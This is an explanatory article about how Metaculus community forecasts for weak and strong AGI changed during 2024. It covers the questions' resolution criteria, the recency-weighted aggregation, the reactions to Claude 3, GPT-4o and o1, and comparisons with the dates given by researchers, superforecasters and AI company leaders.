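# Metaculus AGI forecasts in 2024, from Claude 3 to o1

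## The two Metaculus questions and where they stood before 2024

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone can put a probability on a future event or estimate its date. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it in 2015. Its users have submitted more than ten thousand questions, and over half of those have an answer, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023). Two of the best-known questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can. The weak AGI question opened on 18 January 2020, and its users forecast when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The strong AGI question opened on 23 August 2020 and concerns the first "general" AI system, which must pass harder tests that include robotics.

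Metaculus does not select its forecasters for their knowledge of AI. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that users buy no shares and stake no money, unlike traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket. They compete for places on accuracy leaderboards and, in tournaments, for medals and cash. But forecasters get a score only when a question resolves (when Metaculus declares the answer), and the two AGI questions are scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200 and 24 December 2199. Unless someone builds the system first, a careless AGI forecast will not affect its author's score before then.

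Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. By its own account, its combined forecast reached the 99.5th percentile in the Astral Codex Ten blog's 2023 prediction contest. But that contest was about events of the coming year, so it is weak evidence of how well Metaculus predicts dates decades away.

### The tests

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) is the weak AGI question; its author is presumably the co-founder. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the resolution criteria, the written tests that settle the question, as they stood in March 2023. A typical college-educated person should find all four easy:

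- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a human and try to tell them apart. The standard is the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, which was for fooling the judges in text conversation.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves ("the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big").
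- Reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The training data may contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though other mathematics problems are fine.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours' worth of play.

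For the strong AGI question, a market on the trading site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, mirrors the criteria. Here it is enough that some humans can do each task:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The organisers instruct the judges to ask difficult questions and to try to unmask the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed.
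- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a human could read. The system may have whatever robot hardware suits the job, and again one demonstration is enough.
- Score at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that people usually call MMLU. It covers 57 subjects, so one bad subject is enough to fail.
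- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single attempt at each. Generating many programs and submitting the best one does not count.

Both questions require one "unified" system that should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs behind a common front end. It makes both questions stricter than any single test on the list suggests, because the same system has to pass every test, and the answer depends on whichever test is passed last.

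Neither question requires a formal test of the system, however. A credible statement by its developers that it meets the criteria can settle either one. If people dispute the claim on the weak AGI question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. A vote by such a committee can also resolve the strong AGI question on its own. Both questions resolve to the date when the system was first publicly described, even if the judgement comes later.

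Medians from different years are only comparable if the wording stayed put, and it did not quite. An early copy of the weak AGI question defined "an artificial general intelligence" where the March 2023 copy has "AI system". That edit changed the label and left the tests alone: the limit of ten SAT exams is in both copies. The strong AGI question must have changed more. It opened in August 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not publish APPS until May 2021, so the programming test cannot be part of the original text. Strong medians from before then answer a somewhat different question. Metaculus, in its FAQ, allows administrators to clarify an open question after weighing fairness to people who have already forecast, and prefers that they do it early. (Forecasters' complaints about the criteria belong with the 2024 forecasts.)

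### How many forecasts make one date

On a date question, each user enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus ranks all users' latest forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the forecast at rank i a weight proportional to e^√i. It then combines the weighted distributions into one, called the community prediction. Journalists quote the median, the date by which the community prediction gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The dates for 25% and 75% are the ends of the interquartile range.

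The weights lead to a rule of thumb: on a question with n forecasters, it takes about √n new forecasts to move the community prediction much. For n = 1,437, roughly the size of the strong AGI question late in 2024, √n is about 38. (Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the question's own page, had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025, which gives 39.)

To see where the rule comes from, add up the weights. The sum of e^√i over the first m ranks is close to 2(√m − 1)e^√m, so the newest k forecasts hold a share of about

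1 − [(√(n−k) − 1) · e^√(n−k)] / [(√n − 1) · e^√n].

With n = 1,437, the newest k = 38 forecasters, fewer than 3% of the total, hold 40% of the weight. The newest 51 hold half of it, and the newest 200 hold about 94%. A headline about what "more than a thousand forecasters" expect therefore mostly reflects the couple of hundred who forecast most recently.

For example, an AGI question had 298 forecasters in 2022, so under this rule 17 or 18 new forecasts should have been enough to shift its median. The median moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week that brought almost that many.

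Metaculus still gave recent forecasts more weight in 2024. A notice on the site that April, *now you can reaffirm your predictions*, encouraged users to re-enter old forecasts unchanged because recent ones count for more in the aggregate. The FAQ still described a recency-weighted median in October 2025. The exact formula, however, comes from earlier descriptions, so 38 is best read as "a few dozen".

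This design lets the forecast respond quickly to news but adds some noise. Nikos Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, called the recency-weighted median "a bit jumpy". He recomputed community predictions with one user left out at a time. More than 90% of contributions changed the accuracy score by 2% or less, but a single person could sometimes change it by 5–10%, even on questions with over a hundred forecasters.

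The weights in the community prediction don't depend on forecasters' skill. Until November 2024, Metaculus also computed a "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to users with better track records. The two were almost equally accurate on questions that resolved in 2021, with a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better) of 0.107 for the Metaculus prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction.

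### The medians from 2020 to 2023

The most useful figures for these years come from *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder that gives current and older medians for both questions. The article mentions Microsoft researchers' claim, published in late March 2023, to have glimpsed AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), a repost of the article's opening, is dated 18 July 2023. The "current" medians therefore date from between late March and 18 July 2023, and those from "a year ago" date from spring or early summer 2022.

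Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute recorded both medians on 31 October 2022, the day their forecasting tournament ended. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, gives rounded figures for March 2023.

| Recorded | Weak AGI question | Strong AGI question | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
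| Spring or early summer 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| March 2023 | a little over two years away | about ten years away | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
| Late March to mid-July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

The 2050 figure deserves little weight because only about 20 people had forecast at the start, and four or five newcomers could have moved it. By the time of the Decoder's article, 747 people had forecast.

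The median forecast then moved earlier by just over 16 years on the weak AGI question and about 26 years on the strong one, within roughly a year. Most of this change came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of October, the weak median had already moved by about 14 years and the strong one by about 17, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 can account for at most the remaining 2 or so years on the weak question and 9 or so on the strong one.

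People who watched the fall had other explanations. One team in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament noted that the Metaculus forecast for AGI had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", and attributed this to a run of new models that included the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. A commenter on LessWrong suggested the cause was chain-of-thought prompting, the discovery that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. These explanations are plausible, but the recorded medians are too far apart in time to distinguish between them.

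Another LessWrong commenter noticed that the forecasts were inconsistent. Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will arrive. A superintelligence could presumably pass the strong AGI question's tests, so that interval should be at least as long as the gap between the two AGI dates, but it was shorter. The mismatch remained on 30 October 2025, when 332 forecasters put superintelligence 33 months after weak AGI while the two AGI medians were more than five years apart. Different people answer each question, and nothing in the method makes their answers consistent.

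### A straight line to October 2025

The March 2023 LessWrong discussion included a plot, made with code by Rylan Schaeffer, of the strong AGI forecast against the date on which it was made. A straight line through the points fell by 5.5 forecast years per calendar year. If that trend continued, the forecast date for AGI would equal the current date at 2025.77, or 9 October 2025. An earlier pull of the data had given a slope of 6.5 and a date of 2025.44, about four months sooner.

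The line did not fit the data well even then. With a slope of 5.5 and a crossing at 2025.77, its value in March 2023 was about 2040, while the actual median was around 2033. The fit was poor because the forecasts drifted later throughout 2021 and then fell steeply. (The change in the criteria might explain some of the 2021 drift, but without the old wording that is a guess.) When someone refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the slope rose to 16 years per year and the predicted date for AGI became 31 October 2023. The new line was closer to the actual median in March 2023, at about 2033, but its predicted date was less plausible, and commenters pointed out that the choice of model was determining the result.

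Extending any such line is also a problem, because forecasters who expect their median to be five years earlier by next spring should move it today. A trend in past forecasts shows that news kept surprising forecasters in the same direction, and it will continue only if news keeps surprising them at the same rate.

The forecast did not keep moving earlier by 5.5 years every year, as the line assumed. On 30 October 2025, three weeks after the date the line gave for AGI, the page for Anthony's question, which also displays the strong question, showed a strong median of June 2033, with an interquartile range from October 2028 to June 2045. That median was more than a year and a half later than the Decoder's figure from 2023, more than two years before.

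The Decoder's medians of January 2026 and October 2031 are the baseline for 2024. They were more than five months old when the year began, and either date could have moved in that time, since a few dozen people can shift the median on these questions.

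## The forecasts through 2024: Claude 3, GPT-4o and o1

The strong median began 2024 about where The Decoder had found it in 2023. In February it stood at 2031, according to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of forecasts published in March 2024. The survey doesn't specify which Metaculus question it means, but the weak median was already years earlier than 2031. A later passage in the survey gives 2030. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* gives only a combined range, 2031 to 2038 as of 29 January, for the markets and forecasting sites it tracked, including Metaculus.

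Convergence Analysis also gives 2041 as the strong median for February 2023. The median had been 2040 at the end of October 2022 and was around 2033 in March 2023. If all three figures are right, it hardly moved in the three months after ChatGPT came out, then fell by about eight years within weeks, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4. The 2024 figures show no similar drop.

### Claude 3

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. All three could read images as well as text. Anthropic reported that Opus, the largest, scored 86.8% on MMLU and 88.5% on Winogrande, compared with 86.4% and 87.5% for GPT-4. Like GPT-4 a year earlier, Opus fell slightly short of the 90% that the strong AGI question requires on MMLU and the weak AGI question requires on Winograd schemas.

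Early users rated Claude 3 Opus on par with the best existing model. In *AI #55*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tracked its position on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Opus started behind GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's updated GPT-4, and caught up to within the margin of error after another 20,000 votes for the new Claude models. Matching the leading model is a weak reason to change a forecast that puts AGI in the 2030s.

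No median from the weeks after Claude 3's release has turned up to compare with the February figure, so the release's effect on the forecast cannot be measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), a forecasting newsletter from the week after the release, discusses forecasting bots and superforecasters' views of AI risk, but its text quotes no AGI date.

### GPT-4o, and Aschenbrenner's 2027

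OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The company's earlier voice mode had used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another read the reply aloud. GPT-4 therefore never received the speaker's tone, and users waited 5.4 seconds on average for an answer. GPT-4o handled text, images and audio in a single network and answered speech in 0.32 seconds on average, about as fast as a person does. OpenAI reported that it scored 88.7% on MMLU.

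GPT-4o's speed and single network arguably mattered more to the strong AGI question than its extra two points on MMLU. The question's Turing test lasts two hours and includes audio, and a judge would soon notice a partner who paused for five seconds before every sentence. The question also requires one unified system. But GPT-4o brought no progress on assembling the model car. No median from just before or just after the announcement has turned up, so GPT-4o's effect on the forecast can't be measured either.

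In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. *Aschenbrenner wrote a forecast. The market read a budget* (Jankowski, 2024) quotes its thesis that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner extended two trends, in the computing power used for training and in the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that each was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of roughly three), or a factor of ten a year combined. To these he added "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He also forecast that models would get more processing while producing answers, as Dubach noted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. OpenAI released a model that worked this way three months later.

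The only medians from the middle of the year, 2027 for the weak question and 2032 for the strong one, come from a forum exchange about the essay. The exchange is undated, but it must be later than the essay, and one participant describes 2027 as three years away, so it probably dates from the second half of 2024. It could have taken place before or after o1's release.

Aschenbrenner's forecast was closer to Metaculus's than the participants suggested. By AGI he meant a system that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. It would not have to assemble a model car, as Metaculus's strong criteria require. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which does not mean he put the odds above 50%. By December, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a system would meet the strong criteria by July 2027.

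On 22 July, Metaculus opened *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions about the world after AGI arrives. The series may have brought back enough users to move the medians of the separate questions about when AGI will arrive. Crediting a summer movement in those medians to GPT-4o would require ruling out this effect.

### o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. Chain-of-thought prompting was more than two years old by then, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way unprompted. During training, the model works through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering, and rewards for good results make the reasoning that led to them more likely. OpenAI published few details, but reported that the model had learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into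 simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one failed.

A simple calculation shows why this checking helps. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and the model has an independent 2% chance of getting each one wrong. Its chance of getting through all 50 is 0.98^50, or 36%. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, that chance rises to 0.99^50, or 61%. Checking takes more computation, since the model has to write more text per answer.

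On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts.

OpenAI found that accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think per answer, which was arguably the most important result for forecasters. Until then, the usual way to get a better model was a larger training run, so forecasts depended heavily on how fast companies could build data centres and whether they would run out of training text. Now a company could also get better answers from an existing model by using more computation on each one. This weakened the argument that progress would stall for lack of text.

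o1's longer thinking helped with some of the resolution criteria more than others. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects and averaged above 90%, which met the strong question's condition for the average. The question also requires at least 75% in every subject, which the average can't confirm. The programming condition allows only one attempt per problem, which rules out methods like the 1,000 attempts, but a long chain of thought counts as one attempt, so o1 could search for a solution within the rule. Longer thinking is of little obvious use for assembling a car or playing a video game in real time. In an undated note about GPT-4, Andy Matuschak thought it was close to passing three of the weak question's four tests and saw playing *Montezuma's Revenge* in real time as the obstacle.

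Some evidence suggests that o1's gains went beyond problems with checkable solutions. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus entered four forecasting bots, identical except for their language models, in one of its tournaments. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* gives o1-preview a score of 6.6 relative to the other bots, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 12.1, and GPT-4o a score of 1.3 (−3.6 to 6.1). The intervals overlap, so o1-preview's advantage is likely but not certain. The professional human forecasters' median forecast was still more accurate than all 32 bots in the comparison.

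The effect of o1 on the AGI medians is as unclear as that of the two earlier models. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), published four days after the o1 preview, quotes no AGI median in its text, but it does show the risk of guessing causes. Its author, Scott Alexander, first linked one market's movement to "Strawberry", OpenAI's code name for o1, then realised that the timing was wrong. The market had moved because a Google DeepMind system came close to a gold medal in mathematics in July.

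A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* refers to a "dramatic shortening in timelines" after ChatGPT and suggests that reasoning models shortened them further. That may be true of many people, but the strong median shows no sign of this further shortening by December.

### The year's medians

The most reliable figure from 2024 is in the 22 December copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which shows a median forecast of 1 January 2032 for strong AGI. Even this figure doesn't reflect only the reaction to o1, because OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, two days earlier.

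The medians for the weak AGI question are harder to date. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, with 1,554 forecasters, in one copy of the page and 14 October 2026, with 1,581, in a later copy. Each copy has two conflicting dates, one in December 2024 and one in early 2025. Between 22 December and 22 February, the strong question gained 62 forecasters, or one a day. The weak question gained 27 between its two copies, which is three a day if the December dates are right and 0.8 a day if the later ones are. The later dates fit better, unless o3 caused a rush of new forecasters.

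| Recorded | Weak median (interquartile range) | Strong median (interquartile range) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January 2024 | none given | 2031 to 2038, across several sites | AI Impacts |
| February 2024 | none given | 2031 | Convergence Analysis |
| After the June 2024 essay, probably the same year | 2027 | 2032 | forum exchange |
| 22 December 2024 | none given | 1 January 2032 (26 July 2027 to 9 April 2043) | Metaculus |
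| 21 December 2024 or 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 (10 September 2025 to 5 October 2029) | none given | Metaculus |
| 30 December 2024 or 2 March 2025 | 14 October 2026 (1 September 2025 to 8 May 2029) | none given | Metaculus |

From February to December, the strong median moved later by between a day and a year, or by up to two years if the 2030 figure in Convergence Analysis' survey is right. The three releases may still have pulled it earlier while something else pushed it back, and it may have swung widely between the recorded dates.

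Because the median stayed near 2032, the forecast wait for AGI became shorter as time passed. The Decoder reported a median of October 2031 when that date was more than eight years away. On 22 December 2024, the median was 1 January 2032, which was seven years away. If Metaculus users had kept expecting AGI in eight years, their median would have moved to the end of 2032 by then. The forecast wait for weak AGI also fell, from at least two and a half years to about two, although the median moved from January to December 2026.

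A forecast should drift later if a year passes with neither AGI nor any surprise. Suppose forecasters had given AGI a 4% chance of arriving during 2024. When it doesn't arrive, they remove that 4% and rescale the rest, so the new median is the date that used to mark 52%. The December forecast puts 25 percentage points between January 2032 and April 2043, or about 2.2 points a year. At that rate, a shift of two points would move the median about 11 months later. The true shift is probably smaller, since the probability is likely denser near the median. A drift from some point in 2031 to the start of 2032 is about what one would expect if the year's news had matched expectations.

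The strong question's interquartile range spans nearly 16 years, and most of it lies after the median. Measured from 22 December 2024, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 2.6, 7.0 and 18.3 years away. Each wait is about 2.7 times the one before, so the forecast is close to symmetrical in proportional terms. This shape is natural for an event that could come soon but has no latest possible date. The weak question has a similar shape on a smaller scale, with waits of roughly 0.7, 2.0 and 4.8 years if the December date is right.

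Part of the width comes from disagreement between forecasters. The variance of the community prediction is the average of their individual variances plus the variance of their individual means. If half the weight belonged to people who were sure of 2028 and half to people who were sure of 2040, the combined range would be 12 years wide even though nobody was uncertain. The published quartiles don't separate individual uncertainty from disagreement. Some of the disagreement may also be about what the question means, as it was in the forum exchange.

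### The dispute over the criteria

One participant called the Metaculus timeline "already highly unreasonable given the resolution criteria" and thought both dates should be later, objecting to two conditions. In a Turing test, a judge can ask how to make chemical weapons, and any mainstream chatbot, however clever, will reveal itself by responding with a lecture about its principles. A leading model is also very unlikely to meet the limit on SAT exams in its training data, and this is hard to check because companies don't like to disclose what they train on.

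The SAT objection is the stronger of the two, but it applies only to the weak question. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 on the SAT's mathematics section, well above the required 600, so the ability existed before 2024. The remaining obstacle was the limit on training data. To meet it, a company would have to deliberately filter out the exams and vouch for having done so, and few have a commercial reason to do that. The Turing-test problem looks easier to solve, since a developer could train a model to brush off such a question as a person would, but someone still has to actually build that version.

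The other participant defended the forecasters more than the medians, arguing that the questions were bad. All their tasks are short, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most office workers, whose work extends over long periods. The chatbots' refusals or the robot's car task could also delay resolution until well after very powerful systems exist. It was therefore unclear whether users were forecasting the written criteria or their own idea of AGI. The critic replied that users of a leading forecasting site ought to read the criteria, and called forecasting by feel a sign of "epistemic rot".

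In December the weak and strong medians were about five years apart, which is a little evidence that forecasters didn't ignore the questions and enter a personal date for AGI in both. But the words "weakly general" and "general" in the titles could be enough to produce that gap, so it doesn't prove that anyone thought about SAT exams or model cars.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote an overview of expert AGI forecasts, considers the strong criteria both too strict and too lax. They include robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI could do remote jobs or help with research long before it can assemble the car. But they don't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. AI that can do most remote jobs may therefore arrive before or after the median forecast of 2032, even if that forecast is right about when the criteria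 will be met.

Defenders of the question have answered that even a mediocre proxy for AGI can show how much people have changed their minds. That argument works if forecasters misread the question in the same way every year, and it is strongest for 2022 and 2023, when the median fell by decades. The median changed by at most a year or two during 2024, and a few dozen new forecasters who read the criteria differently could have caused that.

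## The same year's dates from researchers, superforecasters and company leaders

In 2024, Metaculus users expected AGI about 15 years earlier than AI researchers did, and nearly 30 years earlier than a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range forecasting questions. Most company leaders gave even earlier dates than Metaculus users. But these groups answered different questions, and some answered before ChatGPT came out.

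### AI researchers

In January 2024, AI Impacts published the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023, after GPT-4 but before any of the 2024 models.

The survey's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming science continues without major disruption, the 1,714 people who answered gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the dates for the same probabilities were 2029 and 2060.

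Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the 2047 date combines very different opinions. Henshall reports in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (2024) that 10% of the experts thought AGI was as likely as not by 2030, while 18% didn't expect it until after 2100.

The survey also asked 774 people when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years after HLMI. The gap makes little sense if both groups understood the questions as written. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Both questions also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

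The wording of the questions probably caused the gap. Before answering the occupations question, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have led them to choose a later date. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that respondents were thinking of jobs where customers would prefer a human, such as priest, although the survey told them to ignore such preferences. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right, but the gap isn't limited to one sample, since it also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

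A smaller change in question format also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their 50% point was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, and their 50% point was 34 years away. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally. The first format alone would have given about 2040, and the second about 2057, a difference as large as the gap between the researchers and Metaculus.

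The task forecasts are also slightly inconsistent with the HLMI date. Respondents expected AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or by about 2050. The median date for HLMI was three years earlier, even though HLMI should include that ability. As on Metaculus, different people answered each question.

The 13-year shift between the two surveys is easier to trust than the date itself, because both surveys used the same wording. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

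### Superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the results as of 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

One tournament question was about the date of "advanced AI". Its criteria included the strong AGI question's Turing test, question-answering test and programming test, but used *Montezuma's Revenge* from the weak AGI question instead of the model car. Hadshar ranks it as harder than the weak question and easier than the strong one. That ranking assumes the car is harder than the game, which seems reasonable given the state of robotics in 2022.

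The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. On the same day, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. The tournament's question was between those two in difficulty, so a consistent Metaculus forecast for it would have been between 2028 and 2040, at least 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' median.

Their dates also depended on the wording. The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, which Henshall summarises as a date of about 2070. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to cheaply replace human labour, or transform the world to a similar degree, by 2070. In the same survey, about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years,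 but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070.

Forecasters who expected a long wait argued that new breakthroughs might be necessary, that training data might run short and that the last part of the problem could be most of the work, as with driverless cars. One team pointed out that probably nobody was trying to build a system with exactly these four abilities, so a developer might leave the Atari game until late. Those who expected AGI sooner cited recent language and image models and the possibility that larger models would keep improving.

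Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, had much earlier dates. On 21 January 2023, eight of its members gave AGI an average 31% chance by 2030, with individual answers from 20% to 40%, and a 50% chance by 2041. The widely quoted 28% by 2030 comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that fitted curves to the eight forecasts and combined them differently. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. It told its members to follow the spirit of this definition and not worry about odd cases.

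### Company leaders

Henshall traces the company leaders' early dates to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that training AI on ever more data and computing power will lead to AGI with only modest technical advances. Researchers had found that language models get smoothly better at predicting text as training grows. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *Time* that this discovery had convinced him in 2019 that AGI might be much closer than most people thought. The hypothesis has a gap, though, because the trend in text prediction doesn't show how well a model must predict text to count as AGI.

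Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, was the only leader to attach a probability to a date. EDRM's *Shane Legg’s Vision* (2023) reports that in an interview on 26 October 2023 he stood by his old forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Dwarkesh Podcast's notes for the interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, describe him as expecting "AGI around 2028".

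His colleague Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was vaguer, saying at a conference on 2 May 2023 that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023). In an early 2024 interview on the same podcast as Legg, he avoided a firm date but implied that AGI-like systems were on track for 2030, and said he wouldn't be surprised to see them "in the next decade", according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Demis Hassabis*.

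Henshall reported in January 2024 that Altman believed AGI could arrive in the next four or five years. That September, Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)" but could take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, notes that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is just under fourteen. Counted from the essay's date, 23 September, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038. The Metaculus median for strong AGI falls within it, so Altman's statement was less extreme than it sounded, except that he was talking about superintelligence, which is well beyond AGI.

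Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in August 2023 that "human-level" AI could be two to three years away. In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote that "powerful AI" (he dislikes the term AGI) "could come as early as 2026" but might also be a good deal further off. He described this system in detail:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
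- It can do anything that a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks.
- It has no body, but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment.
- Millions of copies can run at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

The chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu expected AGI later than some other heads of AI companies, calling it "more than 10 years away", according to Lockwood's collection of leaders' forecasts.

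| Who | When asked | Event | Median or claim | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32–34 superforecasters | To 31 October 2022 | "Advanced AI" (four tests) | 2060 | Hadshar |
| 23–24 tournament experts | To 31 October 2022 | "Advanced AI" (four tests) | 2046 | Hadshar |
| Eight Samotsvety forecasters | 21 January 2023 | Passing a hard Turing test | 2041; 31% by 2030 | Samotsvety |
| Hassabis | 2 May 2023 | AGI | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Fortune |
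| Amodei | August 2023 | "Human-level" AI | Could be two to three years away | Henshall |
| 1,714 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 2047; 10% by 2027 | Grace and colleagues |
| 774 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| Legg | 26 October 2023 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2028 | EDRM |
| Altman | Reported January 2024 | AGI | Could be four or five years away | Henshall |
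| Hassabis | Early 2024 | AGI-like systems | On track for 2030, by implication | *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Demis Hassabis* |
| Altman | 23 September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible "in a few thousand days (!)" | Morris |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | "could come as early as 2026" | Amodei |
| Metaculus users | 22 December 2024 | Strong AGI criteria | 1 January 2032 | Metaculus |

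Most of the leaders' statements, like Aschenbrenner's about 2027, are about what could happen, so they are hard to compare with a median. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2026 can truthfully say it could come as early as 2026. Amodei may well have been more optimistic than Metaculus users, but his sentence doesn't prove it.

### Why the dates differ

Different definitions explain part of the gap between researchers and Metaculus. HLMI has to beat human workers at every task, while the strong AGI question has only four tests. Even people who agreed about everything else would probably give a later date for HLMI.

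Definitions may also explain some of the gap between Legg's date and the Metaculus median. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports a later interview in which Legg applied the 2028 date to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He said full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. That means between 2031 and 2034, a range that includes the Metaculus median. But he drew this distinction after 2024, so he may not have had it in mind when he gave his forecast that year.

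The superforecasters and Amodei disagreed with the Metaculus forecasters by more than their dates suggest, because their definitions differed. The superforecasters gave a later date than the Metaculus forecasters gave for strong AGI, even though their target was easier. Amodei thought powerful AI might exist by 2026. His definition doesn't require it to assemble a model car, but it does require intellectual abilities far beyond anything in the Metaculus tests.

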